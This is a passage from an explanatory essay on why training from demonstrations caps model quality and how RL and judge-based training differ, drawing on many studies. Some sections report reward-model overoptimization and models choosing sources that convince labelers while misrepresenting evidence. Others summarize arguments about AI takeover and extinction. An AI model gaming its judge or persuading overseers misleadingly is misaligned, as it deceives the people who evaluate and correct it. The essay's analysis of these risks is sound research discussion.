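Their preferred explanation is that checking is simpler than producing, and that networks need fewer examples to learn simpler things. In their maze example, checking a route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires knowing the right turn at every junction. Direct training has to learn the turns from the comparisons, while RL learns the check first and then only has to search for routes that pass it.

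Two results support this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one gave no clear improvement, as one would expect if judging summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts also barely helped, which counts against the idea that the benefit comes from extra practice. But both methods in this experiment learned from judgments, so it explains why a separate judge can be useful but does not show how much better careful demonstrations would have done.

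### When a student beats its teacher

The strongest evidence against a strict ceiling comes from training without any judge. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small model label questions, often wrongly, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured how much of the gap between the small model and a strong model trained on correct labels this recovered. If the small model scores 60 percent and the strong model scores 90 percent when trained on correct labels, then a strong model that scores 75 percent when trained on the small model's labels has recovered half of the gap.

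On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the researchers changed the loss to let it keep its confident answers where they conflicted with the teacher's labels.

This does not contradict the proof, which assumes that training makes the model match its demonstrators exactly. GPT-4 had learned a lot about these tasks in pre-training. A small number of labels was enough for it to identify the task, and the correct labels fitted what it had learned better than the mistakes did. With longer training or a more predictable teacher, the student might have learned the mistakes too. Burns and colleagues worried that human mistakes would be easier to copy than a small model's, because text written by people is full of them.

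The method also did worst on the task closest to assistant training. When the student was trained to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, it recovered only about a tenth of the gap. A weak teacher can apparently bring out knowledge a strong model already has, but this did not work well for judgments of quality.

### Experts against recent models

The *Llama 2* developers found their model competitive with hired annotators at writing answers. Since then, models have become competitive with professionals on some tasks. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) asked physicians to write the best possible replies in conversations about health. Some physicians worked without AI, and others started from several answers by recent models. The second group improved on answers from September 2024 models but, on average, not on those from April 2025 models. The physicians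 who worked without AI scored well below the models.

For SFT, the skill that matters is writing chat replies. If a physician cannot improve a model's reply, training the model on the physician's version is unlikely to help much. The comparison was not a test of medical skill, because physicians do not normally write chat replies and an AI model did the scoring.

Physicians had also written the scoring criteria, on which the best model scored only about 60 percent. The difference between judging and writing therefore appeared among experts too, since the physicians as a group could still say what a good reply should contain when they could mostly no longer improve the replies by rewriting them.

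OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers a wider range of work. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their jobs and their own solutions, and other members of the same occupation compared these with models' solutions without knowing which was which. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional in just under 48 percent of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71 percent for GPT-5.2. Models have improved since, so the current figure is probably higher.

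Ties count in the model's favor, so a score of 50 percent would not mean that the model equals the professionals. The tasks also come with full instructions and all the necessary files, which real work often lacks. Even so, a developer who now pays a professional to demonstrate such a task once will often get something no better than the model's attempt.

### What judges cannot recognize

Judging has a ceiling of its own, because a judge can reward only what looks better. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are excellent, $s$ the chance that the judge accepts an excellent answer, and $e$ the chance that the judge accepts a poor one. Among the accepted answers, the share of excellent ones is

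$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)e}$$

If 5 percent of the answers are excellent, different judges give these results:

| Accepts excellent answers | Accepts poor answers | Excellent among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 72% |
| 100% | 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 40% | 80% | 3% |

More attempts raise the chance that at least one answer passes, but they don't change these shares. Selection doesn't help if the judge cannot tell good answers from bad ones, as in the third row, and it makes the answers worse if the judge prefers bad ones, as in the last row.

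Stiennon and colleagues produced something like the last row by training too hard against a reward model. Labelers liked the summaries better at first. With further training, the predicted scores kept rising while labelers' preference fell, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The final reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the better version higher only 63 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76 percent of the time.

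Human judges have limits as well. Askell and colleagues had contractors talk to models of five sizes and choose the more helpful and honest replies. Ratings rose steadily with model size from 200 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the flat ratings on the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. If that is right, RL based on those judgments would have done little to favor the better model's answers.

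Factual claims are particularly hard to judge. Nakano and colleagues found that labelers had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, so they made their system cite sources. Checking a claim against a quoted passage is much easier than checking it from scratch. But this approach also rewards the model for choosing passages that will convince a labeler, even if they misrepresent the evidence, and the researchers saw early signs of this. John Schulman raised a similar concern, according to The Decoder, saying that training on human approval rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". He added that labelers were finding it hard to keep up with the models.

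Schulman suggested using other AI models in training, and Nakano and colleagues proposed debates in which models look for evidence on both sides of a claim. Both methods would make the judge stronger without requiring a stronger human writer. Where a program can replace the judge, the ceiling depends on how good the program's tests are. Advice, essays and research plans have no such tests, so better judging matters most there.

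### Imitation as a safety measure

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter see an advantage in the ceiling, treated so far as a defect, because it keeps a system close to human behavior. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could take control of the world and cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very likely not do this. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and caused extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

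Cohen and Hutter defend this claim against six counterarguments, which they restate in their own words. They attribute one to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In this argument, accurate prediction takes effort, so a system that predicts people well may need an internal part that decides what to compute next. That part's goal is accuracy, and nearly any goal is easier to reach with control over the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that everything this part has ever affected lies inside the computation. The simplest account of its situation is that its choices have no effects elsewhere, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

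Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the Reddit summarization work, makes another, stranger argument. A predictor has to consider many explanations of its data, and one is that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data to insert a well-timed false prediction later. A predictor that gave this explanation enough weight might output the false prediction. Cohen and Hutter answer that the explanation is needlessly complicated, since the same data can be explained more simply without the beings. Christiano regards his argument as only possibly correct.

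Both replies assume that training favors simple explanations. That is plausible, but the model's failure on Abreu and colleagues' two-step questions is a small reason to doubt it.

A more practical objection is that few assistants are imitators in this sense. A faithful copy of another model, especially one trained with RL, may not resemble a person. The argument also concerns only extinction. People lie, steal and sabotage, so a good imitation of them could too.

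Some forms of judged training may also be riskier than others. In the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman told Patel that training on human feedback "does feel very safe", because the model is only trying to write a message that a person will approve of. He was less sure about long tasks in which a model uses tools and takes many actions before anyone judges the result. In those tasks, he said, the model might have an incentive to take steps that would make no sense to a human.

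## What correct answers leave unsaid about wrong ones

A demonstration gives the model only a good answer, whereas a judge can also reject a bad one. SFT makes all other answers less likely, because probabilities sum to 1. But a single demonstration doesn't show which of those answers are false and which just reword the correct one, so training lowers the probability of both by the same rule.

### How one demonstration changes the alternatives

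A language model first computes a number for every possible next token, called a logit, and then turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For simplicity, treat each answer as a single token, and suppose the demonstrator gave answer $c$. The loss is then

$$-\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - 1[k = c]$, where $1[k=c]$ equals 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 for every other answer. Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss, so the change is proportional to

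$$1[k = c] - p_k$$

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the same expression for every token of a longer answer.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model divides its probability among "Canberra", "Sydney" and a correct rewording, "It's Canberra". The demonstrator wrote "Canberra". The last column uses a step size of 1 to make the change easy to see.

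| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.68 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.14 |

Sydney's logit falls further than the rewording's only because Sydney started out more likely. If Sydney had started at a probability of 0.20 and the rewording at 0.30, training would have lowered the logit of the rewording more, even though the rewording is correct and Sydney is false.

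The push also fades as the demonstrated answer becomes more likely. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) estimates that the actual next token in ordinary human text has a probability of roughly 0.60 to 0.85, because there are usually several ways to continue, and treats this as a natural brake on SFT. The brake also slows the correction of errors, since a false answer that still has a probability of 0.05 gets a push of only −0.05.

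More demonstrations of the same question can separate the two alternatives. If a share $q_k$ of the demonstrators give answer $k$, the average change in its logit is proportional to $q_k - p_k$. When half of them write "Canberra" and half write "It's Canberra", the logit for "Canberra" in the table stays the same, the logit for "It's Canberra" rises by 0.3, and the logit for "Sydney" falls by 0.3 because no demonstrator wrote it. But most prompts come with only one answer, and having more may not help much in practice. In *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025), SFT on all the correct answers to each question worked no better than SFT on one of them, while training on preference pairs gave larger gains.

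### When bad answers become more likely

The table assumes that training can change each logit separately. In a real model, all logits depend on the same parameters, so training on one answer also changes the logits of similar answers, and can raise them.

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained OPT-350M, a small language model with 350 million parameters, on only the preferred replies from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people had marked one of two replies as better. They also tracked the probability the model gave to the rejected replies. The probabilities of preferred and rejected replies rose together, and the rejected ones sometimes ended up more likely.

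This is possible because a base model assigns most of its probability to text that isn't a reply at all. Training moves probability from that text to replies in general, so both good and bad replies can become more likely. Hong and colleagues give a similar explanation, but add that the loss contains no direct penalty for other tokens. The formula for the loss does include only the demonstrated token, but the logits of the other tokens still get a downward push of $p_k$. In this experiment, that push was evidently too weak to offset the upward pull from similar replies.

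The experiment used one small model, and a rejected reply in this dataset is often just the one a labeler liked less. Ren's later experiments covered more cases, using Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, Ren prepared other replies, including rewordings of the demonstrated answer and replies that did not suit the prompt, and measured their probabilities throughout training.

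The demonstrated answers became steadily more likely. Other replies, both suitable and unsuitable, became more likely at first and less likely later. In Ren's explanation, similarity to the demonstrated answer raises a reply's probability, while the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 lowers it. The first effect weakens as the model becomes confident in the demonstrated answer. Ren compares this to handwriting recognition, where training on a 4 also affects the model's confidence in a similar-looking 9.

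The results suggest that Hong and colleagues saw mainly the early part of this process. Longer training eventually makes bad replies less likely, but it does the same to good rewordings. How a reply's probability changes depends on how closely the reply resembles the demonstration, and a false answer can resemble it very closely. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differs from the correct sentence by one word.

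A model can also reuse part of an answer for a similar question where it is wrong. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that about 72 percent of the invented phrases in SFT models' answers appeared word for word in the training data. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 phrases and judged that the models had borrowed 87 percent of them from answers to other prompts. Since 87 is more than 72, the reviewers presumably worked from phrases already matched to the training data. Their judgments about cause are also somewhat subjective, because a common phrase can appear in both places by coincidence.

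Correct examples can still remove many errors when there is only one acceptable answer. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) describes models that fill gaps in computer code, where a typical error is to use a name that doesn't exist. The researchers built 100,000 pairs of correct and incorrect completions and used only the correct ones for SFT. A model with 3 billion parameters then filled 58.5 percent of the gaps exactly right, compared with 42.8 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model without this training. Models trained with DPO, which used both the correct and incorrect completions, tended to keep writing past the end of the gap.

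The gaps in this experiment were short, often a single name, so nearly every alternative to the correct completion was wrong. Lowering the probability of all the alternatives was therefore the right change. This may also help explain why Askell and colleagues found little difference between imitation and training on comparisons for Python functions, although a function can usually be written in more than one way.

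### The extra weight on unlikely answers

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, describe SFT as a peculiar form of RL. Imagine that the model writes its own answers and receives a reward of 1 when an answer $y$ matches the demonstrator's answer $y^*$ exactly, and 0 otherwise. The direction in which SFT changes the model's parameters is then the average, over the model's own answers, of

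$$\frac{1}{p(y \mid x)}\; 1[y = y^*]\; \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the change in parameters that most quickly raises the log-probability of $y$. Without the factor $1/p$, this would be an ordinary policy gradient, the standard RL update that makes rewarded answers more likely. Under a policy gradient, an answer with probability 0.01 is rewarded only once in a hundred attempts, so it has little influence. SFT gives that one success a weight of 100, which exactly offsets its rarity.

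*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the same update as one in which every demonstrated answer has a weight of 1. The two descriptions agree, since an answer can come either from the dataset with a weight of 1 or from the model with a weight of $1/p$. Wu and colleagues argue that the $1/p$ makes gradients excessively large when the demonstrated answer is unlikely. But the push on a token's own logit is $1 - p$, which never exceeds 1. The weight makes a large difference only in comparison with RL:

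| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push on its logit in SFT | Push without the weight of 1/p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

SFT therefore pushes hardest on the tokens the model least expected. Such a token may be a fact the model has not learned, a typo, or an odd choice of words, and the loss is calculated the same way in each case.

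Wu and colleagues remove the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, a method they call dynamic fine-tuning. They trained models on 100,000 math problems with worked solutions and tested them on five sets of problems. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small math model, rose from 15.9 to 18.0 percent with SFT and to 31.6 percent with dynamic fine-tuning. On olympiad problems, SFT lowered its score from 15.9 to 12.6 percent, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 27.1 percent.

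Some of this gain may arise because the method has an effect similar to lowering the sampling temperature. Multiplying the gradient of $\log p$ by $p$ gives the gradient of $p$, so the method maximizes the model's chance of matching the demonstrator's next token. It does this best by giving all the probability to the most common continuation, as sampling near a temperature of 0 also does. The researchers tested every model at a temperature of 1, where an SFT model still sometimes samples unlikely tokens. They also found that their method pushed token probabilities toward both extremes, as expected if it works like a lower temperature.

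Dynamic fine-tuning did worse than SFT on factual questions. Training with SFT on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had asked online, raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 percent, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1. Wu and colleagues explain that their method reinforces the model's existing predictions, which doesn't help when the model lacks the fact. In such cases, the model may most need to learn a token with a low predicted probability.

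The method does not solve the problem of unlabeled errors either. In the Australian example, it would move the three logits by +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10, half as much as SFT does, and the logits for Sydney and the correct rewording would still fall by the same rule.

### A teacher who leaves out examples

Goldberg makes a more general argument, in which the teacher is negligent or even hostile. A learner that sees only demonstrations depends on the teacher's choice of examples, so the teacher can mislead it by leaving some out. Suppose the teacher gives the capitals of France, Japan and Egypt. Each is also its country's largest city, so a learner that always names the largest city will get all three right. It will be wrong about Australia, but it won't find out if the teacher never mentions that country. If the learner can ask whether Sydney is the capital, a truthful teacher has to say no.

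Goldberg believes this is part of the reason assistants need RL. His argument assumes a teacher who withholds examples but answers every question truthfully. He acknowledges that this may not hold in practice, since real demonstrators are not usually trying to mislead anyone, but he considers it reasonable for a theoretical model.

A teacher could correct this learner with one more demonstration, "Canberra", which contradicts the rule about the largest city. A rule that is too broad, such as one that accepts any Australian city, is harder to correct because it accepts Canberra as well, so no correct example will contradict it.

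In 1967, Mark Gold proved a theorem about this difficulty in language learning. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a modern account. Here a language is a set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one. It sees strings from the true language one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary, who must eventually show every string. After each string, the learner guesses which language is the true one. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

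A learner might have two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. If it guesses "all strings" and the truth is "even length", no example will ever prove the guess wrong. The learner should therefore guess "even length" until it sees a string of odd length. This strategy always succeeds eventually, but no fixed number of examples is enough to be certain, because the adversary can hold back the odd-length strings for any finite number of examples.

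With infinitely many candidates, even this can fail. Here is a simplified version of the proof that Kleinberg and Mullainathan present. The strings are integers, and the candidates are "all integers" and, for every integer $n$, "$n$ and above". The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2 and so on. At some point the learner has to guess "0 and above", or it would fail if that were the truth. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "−1 and above", then shows −2, and so on forever. Every integer eventually appears, so the truth is "all integers", but the learner never stops making wrong guesses.

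Labeled errors remove the difficulty. A learner told that −6 is not in the language can immediately rule out "all integers". If it eventually receives a correct label for every number, it can keep guessing the first candidate on its list that fits the labels so far. Each wrong candidate will eventually conflict with a label, so the learner ends up with the right one.

### Valid output without negative examples

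An assistant has to produce good answers, but it doesn't have to identify all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this makes the task much easier. For any list of infinite languages, even an infinite list, there is an algorithm that eventually produces only new, valid strings without ever seeing a negative example.

In the integer example, the learner only has to name a number larger than any it has seen. Such a number belongs to every candidate that is still possible, so the learner doesn't need to know which candidate is true. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that with other lists of candidates, using the first one that fits the examples can fail because the learner may get stuck on a language that is too large.

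At step $t$, the general algorithm takes the first $t$ candidates on a fixed list and discards any that lack a string it has already received. Among the rest, it finds those contained in every remaining candidate earlier on the list, and produces a new string from the last of these. After enough examples, the true language always passes this containment test. Any later candidate that passes must lie inside the true language, so its strings are valid too.

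The algorithm gives up breadth and may draw its output from an ever smaller part of the true language. In the example with integers, a learner that always names a larger number will never produce a negative one, even if all integers are valid. A similarly cautious assistant might give only correct answers but keep to a narrow range of safe replies. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also extend their result to prompts that the algorithm has to complete, so the limitation doesn't come only from letting it choose its own topic.

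Their theorem weakens the claim that a model needs negative examples to avoid errors. It does not show that SFT avoids errors, because SFT spreads probability to similar answers instead of searching for the smallest language that fits its data. Spreading probability this way is closer to guessing a language that is too large.

### Detecting errors with and without labels

Checking another system's answers is harder than producing valid ones. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that receives true statements one by one and can test whether a language model would produce any particular statement. The detector must eventually determine whether everything the model produces is true.

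They prove that a detector given only true examples can succeed if and only if a learner could identify the true language in Gold's sense. If the learner can identify the language, the detector can check the model's statements against it one by one. Conversely, a learner can use a working detector to identify the language. The true examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks a true statement. The learner rules out candidates that contain false statements by running the detector on each one as if it were a language model's output, which leaves only the true language.

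Identification is impossible for most infinite lists, so detection is too. There are exceptions, and one appears to be the researchers' own example. Their candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and they state that no detector exists for this list. But a learner can identify the language by taking the smallest number it has seen so far, which will eventually be 2 if the truth is "all even numbers". Their theorem then implies that a detector exists. The mistake does not affect the theorem, but this list shows that correct examples can be enough when the candidates have a simple structure.

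With labeled errors, detection is possible for every list. The detector only has to check whether the model would produce any statement labeled false. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is limited, because the proof assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label, which leaves the detector with hardly anything to learn. The researchers leave open how many labels a detector would need and what happens if some are wrong.

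### How far the theorems apply to real models

Gold's impossibility result does not cover a model of fixed size. A model with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has a finite number of possible settings, at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, and a learner can always eventually identify the true language from a finite list. But the example with even-length strings shows that even with two candidates, there is no limit on how many examples the learner may need, and developers have to stop at some point.

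Real demonstrators are also less hostile than the adversary. If examples were drawn at random from "all strings" and half of the draws had odd length, 20 even-length strings in a row would occur only about once in a million times. A learner that saw such a run could be fairly sure that odd-length strings were not allowed. Karbasi and colleagues say their results also hold for examples drawn at random. Presumably this is true only if the learner does not know how often each string should appear, because a learner that knows this can treat a string's absence as evidence.

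SFT can use this kind of evidence when it has enough answers, as the case with two wordings of "Canberra" showed. But a single demonstration is equally weak evidence against the wrong answer "Sydney" and the correct answer "It's Canberra".

A real model also starts with what it learned in pre-training, and a few demonstrations may be enough to bring that out, as a weaker model's labels did for GPT-4. Demonstrators can also describe errors directly, as in "Canberra, not Sydney", which gives the model a negative example inside a correct answer. But they would have to guess which mistakes are worth mentioning, whereas RL can label the mistakes a model actually makes.

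## What training gains from a model's own mistakes

In RL, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital can get a low score, and training then lowers the probability of that answer, whereas SFT has no such step. This difference affects what happens to correct answers other than the demonstrated one, how varied the model's answers remain, and whether the model learns to recover from its errors.

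### What a low score changes

Suppose again that the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.50, "Sydney" 0.30 and "It's Canberra" 0.20. A judge scores both correct answers 1 and "Sydney" 0, so the model's average score is 0.7. The difference between an answer's score and this average is the answer's advantage, $A$. When the model samples answer $c$, the logit of each answer $k$ changes in proportion to

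$$A\,(1[k = c] - p_k)$$

This is the SFT update multiplied by the advantage. For "Sydney", the advantage is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, which reverses the direction. With a step size of 1, the two methods compare as follows:

| Answer | Probability before | Logit change, SFT on "Canberra" | Probability after SFT | Logit change, RL on "Sydney" | Probability after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.68 | +0.35 | 0.63 |
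| Sydney | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.18 | −0.49 | 0.16 |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.14 | +0.14 | 0.20 |

SFT makes the correct rewording about a third less likely, while RL leaves it almost unchanged. If the model samples "Canberra" instead of the wrong answer, the advantage is 0.3 and the rewording's logit falls by 0.06. But the model sometimes samples the rewording too, and gets a good score for it. Averaged over all samples, the logit changes are +0.15 for "Canberra", −0.21 for the wrong answer and +0.06 for the rewording, so both correct answers gain.

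A low score does not show which answer is right, however. The update raises the logits of all the other answers in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" 0.60, "Canberra" 0.35 and "Melbourne" 0.05, and samples "Melbourne". The update raises the probability of "Sydney" to 0.63 and lowers that of "Canberra", the right answer, to 0.34. *SPS* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect, in which penalizing unlikely answers pushes probability onto the most likely one. In ordinary RL this tends to correct itself, because the model samples "Sydney" far more often and gets low scores for that too. The risk is greater when the rejected answers come from another source, since they may not include the model's own most common mistake.

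### Preference pairs and their side effects

For a preference pair with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the loss in DPO is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the model may move from that copy. The formula has the same form as the one WebGPT's reward model used to predict preferences, but an answer's score is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become.

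If each answer had its own logit, training on a pair in which "Canberra" is preferred to "Sydney" would raise Canberra's logit, lower Sydney's by the same amount, and leave the rewording's unchanged. The preferred answer would always become more likely. In a real model it can become less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose both start at a probability of 0.10, and training takes the preferred answer to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, although the model now gives the preferred answer half as often and gives answers outside the pair more often.

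*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) called this likelihood displacement and produced it by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When the preferred and rejected tokens were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one. For example, training a model to prefer "no" to "never" could make it answer "yes". This could not happen if each token's logit were adjusted separately, so it must come from the parameters the tokens share. A change that makes the rejected answer less likely can also make a similar preferred answer less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probability of both answers also fell on test prompts. The effect is not always harmful, since the probability may go to other good answers.

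### Finding the step that went wrong

A long wrong answer usually contains many correct steps, and a low score for the whole answer penalizes them too. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on new math problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

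SFT on these solutions was the baseline. The researchers then had the trained model attempt each problem 100 times, and trained the original base model on up to four of the correct attempts. This worked as well as SFT on twice as many problems. Training on even one self-written solution per problem worked better than training on the stronger models' solutions, apparently because the model's own style was easier for it to learn.

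Adding more self-written solutions eventually stopped helping, and on grade-school problems it made the model worse. The automatic checker checked only final answers, so it accepted solutions that contained wrong or irrelevant steps. When the researchers inserted more such steps into solutions that still ended correctly, a model trained on them did worse than the model that had written the solutions.

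They next tried training on wrong solutions as well. DPO on pairs of whole correct and incorrect solutions was no better than SFT, but finding the step that ruined a solution worked. The researchers cut every wrong solution off after each step and had the model continue from there several times. If 60 percent of continuations from before a step succeed and only 10 percent from after it do, the step has an advantage of −0.5. They then cut the wrong solution off after its worst step and paired it with a correct one. DPO on these pairs worked as well as SFT on eight times as many problems.

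The improvement is smaller than "eight times" makes it sound. Setlur and colleagues estimate that with SFT, the error rate falls in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on grade-school problems and $D^{-0.05}$ on harder ones, where $D$ is the amount of data. Eight times the data therefore means about 27 percent fewer errors on the easier set and 10 percent fewer on the harder one. The method also uses more computation, because the model has to make many extra attempts.

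### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested RL's learning from correct attempts separately from its learning from wrong ones. Their models attempted each of 7,500 math problems eight times, and a program marked the attempts right or wrong. One version trained only on the correct attempts, which amounts to repeated rejection-sampling SFT. Another trained only on the wrong ones, making them less likely. For comparison, they also used GRPO, a common RL method that trains on both and compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem.

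The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AIME is an American high-school contest.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
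| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The version trained only on wrong attempts scored close to GRPO on single attempts and kept its answers varied. Training on correct attempts instead quickly reduced the entropy of the model's answers. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the version trained this way solved fewer problems than the model had before training. It had become better at the solutions it already favored and had lost some of the others.

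A model can train on nothing but penalties without forgetting how to write. This is partly because a wrong solution consists mostly of ordinary words, and the update formula gives a word with a probability of 0.99 a push of only 0.01 times the advantage. The penalties also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem.

The freed probability goes to answers the model was already fairly likely to give, so the method depends on the model having good alternatives. Another result, from Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long line of reasoning first, is consistent with this. With the reasoning mode off, training on wrong attempts alone raised its MATH score to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it scored with the mode on before this training. Training on correct attempts alone did not improve its score.

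The differences on AIME are less reliable than they look, because the contest has only 30 problems and a gap of 6.6 percentage points is two problems. Zhu and colleagues also worked mainly with Qwen models, and they report that performance declined when training on wrong attempts continued for hundreds of steps.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment with three models and got less favorable results. On a similar Qwen math model, training on wrong attempts alone only matched ordinary RL at 32 attempts. It worsened a model that had already learned reasoning from a stronger one, and it eventually made a general base model produce garbled text. Training on correct attempts alone taught the base model to guess answers without working them out. In a test of different weightings, results were best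 when wrong attempts counted twice as much as correct ones.

The 2026 follow-ups suggest that both correct and wrong attempts are necessary. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) removed the wrong attempts from GRPO. A 0.5-billion-parameter model then collapsed within 20 steps, with its answers getting shorter and its scores falling, while full GRPO remained stable. On number puzzles, models trained only on correct attempts skipped the reasoning and just wrote an answer. *EAPO* (2026) found the same effect on variety with open-ended questions. Entropy fell under training on good answers and stayed higher under training on bad ones.

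This pattern has exceptions, although *EntroPIC* (2025) presents it as a general result for right-or-wrong scores. In the Australian example, penalizing "Sydney" reduces the entropy, because "Canberra" was already the most likely answer and gains the most probability. Tang and colleagues found that penalizing likely individual tokens raised entropy, while penalizing unlikely ones lowered it. Penalizing wrong answers therefore preserves variety mainly when the model strongly favors them.

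### Which mistakes are worth learning from

Plausible mistakes are more useful for training than absurd ones. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) describes a system that trains one copy of a model on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then chooses answers by the difference between their log-probabilities. The copy trained on correct answers did not become much less likely to give plausible wrong answers. The other copy learned to tell plausible wrong answers from correct ones it had never trained on. This supports the argument that good examples alone teach a model little about plausible mistakes.

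It also helps if the model makes the mistake itself. When a model solves a problem on every attempt, all its scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and, as *ReNCE* (2026) points out, the model learns nothing from it under GRPO. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tests ways of adding a wrong solution in such cases. Asking the model to write a whole incorrect solution worked better on average than replacing the final answer of a correct one or having the model continue from a given start toward a chosen wrong answer. Replacing the final answer probably works less well because penalizing a correct solution with a false last line mostly penalizes correct reasoning.

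Varied mistakes are easier to fix than uniform ones. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RL improved performance much more on problems where the model's wrong answers differed. A misconception that the model repeats every time is hard to remove through training, just as it is hard to outvote when answers are sampled at a low temperature.

### Errors that compound

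Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake. A good driver stays in the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few views from the edge of the road. If a model trained on these recordings drifts to the edge, it has few examples of how to steer back and may drift further.

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell showed how many errors this can cause. If a copy makes its first mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and then gets every later step wrong, the expected number of wrong steps over $H$ steps is about $\epsilon H^2/2$ when $\epsilon H$ is small. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, that is about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and 19 in a task of 200. If the copy recovered from every mistake immediately, the numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

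Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is avoidable with the loss that SFT uses. Let $R$ be the highest possible total score, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of models the learner can choose from. The earlier analysis limited the copy's shortfall to something proportional to

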